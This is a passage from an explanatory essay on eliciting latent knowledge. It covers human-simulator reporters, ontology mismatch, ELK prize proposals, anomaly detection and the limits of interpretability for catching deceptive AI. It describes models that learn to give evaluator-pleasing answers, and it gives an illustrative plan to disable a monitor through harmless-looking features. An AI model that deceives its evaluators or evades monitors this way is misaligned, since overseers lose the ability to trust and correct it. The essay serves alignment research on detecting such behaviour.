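|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | "No" | "No" |
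| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, because in the last case people would give the wrong label. Both reporters therefore have the same training error. If the data do include some cases that people mislabeled, the human simulator has the lower training error, because it reproduces their mistakes.

The problem would be easier if the predictor had one variable for "the diamond is in the vault", since researchers could look for that variable and read it. But the predictor may instead record what is at each point in space, so the translator has to search those points for a diamond. Worse, it may use variables that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, and it makes the correct translation hard to find and hard to recognise.

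The basic problem can arise without a mismatch. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume that the model and its developers use the same variables, and prove that training may still produce a model that gives the answers its evaluator would accept, even if every evaluation during training is correct. This holds if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method has no preference among models that perform equally well.

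The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't show that the training will usually fail, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside partly because it is hard to say what an honest answer would be if nothing in the model corresponds to the variable in a question.

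### Proposed answers

One proposal is to improve the training data by having AI assistants explain difficult cases to people. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network to predict well may take much less computing power than training assistants that can explain everything it has learned. People could instead adopt the network's own model of the world, but that model might have no concept of a diamond.

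Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person seems harder than looking up a fact. Whether this works depends on how closely the predictor's concepts match human ones. Suppose describing how a person interprets a video takes a million bits. If the predictor has a single variable for the diamond, the translator might need only a hundred bits, and the penalty would favour it. But if the translation takes ten million bits, the penalty would favour the human simulator. Penalising computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but it could fail in a similar way.

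In 2022, the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 for new ideas, from 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to require that the reporter's answers change only slightly when the predictor's activations change slightly. If a thief covers the camera slightly faster each time, the human simulator should fail this test, because its answer would change suddenly once the cover went up too fast to see. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding "not" is a small change that should reverse the answer.

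An ELK proposal could win a prize from the Alignment Research Center by surviving the known counterexamples, without solving the problem. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the problem unsolved "in the worst case" and says that such cases may or may not arise in practice.

Later work has tried to find what a model knows without relying on human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test of one such method in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model had no indication that the sun mattered. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that when researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their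 accuracy. These methods tend to find whatever distinction is most prominent in the model, which may not be the one that matters for safety.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* is more optimistic and suggests truth probes could help, since some generalise reasonably well from limited data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying reliability, telling it how reliable each is, then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This might work if the model extends the pattern correctly. But no training example comes from an evaluator that knows everything the model knows, so the model could instead learn to imitate a very careful person.

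The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different approach that avoids translation. It aims to distinguish forecasts in which the diamond stays safe from those in which someone tampers with the camera. A detector would learn how the predictor normally produces a picture of the diamond and raise an alarm when the predictor produces one in an unusual way. In principle, this could work even if nobody can name the variables involved.

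Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They found that some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the method may be good enough when little is at stake. An alarm also shows only that something is unusual, and many unusual computations will be harmless. The Alignment Research Center is still trying to use explanations of a network's mechanisms to detect misalignment, an effort its executive director calls "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

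### Must a dangerous plan involve a familiar concept?

There is a good case that safety doesn't require full coverage, because the harms people most want to prevent involve things they already understand, such as theft, injury or a disabled camera. Christiano and colleagues point out that the vault's owner doesn't need to know how the tampering works. She can reject the plan if she learns from the model that the camera no longer shows what is happening. Smith and colleagues also think that "a decent approximation" of a model's computation might be enough to detect deception.

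Chess gives some support to this view. A player may not understand why AlphaZero moves its bishop to a strange square, but McGrath and colleagues were able to read an overall evaluation of the position from the network. From that evaluation, the player could learn that the position is bad without understanding the plan. A safety monitor could likewise look for a harmful outcome and ignore the steps that lead to it.

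One reply is that a harmful plan could run through features that nobody has labelled. Even if researchers understand all but a few per cent of a model's neurons, the remaining ones could be the ones that matter. Barez and colleagues add that features with harmless labels can contribute to deception. They imagine a safety team that checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing and wrongly concludes that the model has become safer. For example, a plan to switch off a monitor might use accurately labelled features for file permissions, scheduled tasks and log files, which would be dangerous only in combination.

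This reply is weaker against a monitor that looks for outcomes, because such a monitor can work even if the plan's steps are strange. But it works only if the model represents the outcome. The vault's predictor must take tampering into account to forecast the picture, but a system that cuts hospital costs might harm patients without representing patients at all. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI system that forecasts society using alien principles that don't refer to individual people.

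Even if the model represents the harm, the monitor has to read that representation correctly in cases that people can't judge. A probe trained only on obvious tampering might detect what looks suspicious to a person instead of the tampering itself. In the optimistic case, researchers therefore have less to explain, but they still need a direct translator for a few important concepts.

### How much weight interpretability can bear

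Much of the interpretability work on frontier models in 2026 produced leads for auditors. For example, an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Claude's unexpected answers in Russian to faulty training data. Detecting this problem would have been just as useful if most of the model had remained unexplained.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI, according to *Week 6*, a reading list from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT. He thinks it should be one of several layers of defence, not the central one.

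Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 survey, which recommends that developers state how much of a model they examined and with which tools. For example, instead of claiming that "no deception circuit exists", a developer would say that they found none among the components scoring in the top 10% for influence on the output. Developers should also say whether they examined the model itself or a more interpretable substitute, such as a sparse autoencoder, because a mechanism that is absent from the substitute may still be present in the model.

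Combining safeguards helps most when they fail in different cases. Suppose that a search for dangerous features and a set of behavioural tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous models will pass both. But if both methods depend on someone having thought of the danger, they may miss mostly the same models, and close to 10% could pass both. Adding an anomaly detector that missed 40% of dangerous models, independently of the other two, would reduce that 10% to 4%. A fairly poor safeguard that doesn't need a list of human concepts could therefore help more than another good safeguard that relies on one.
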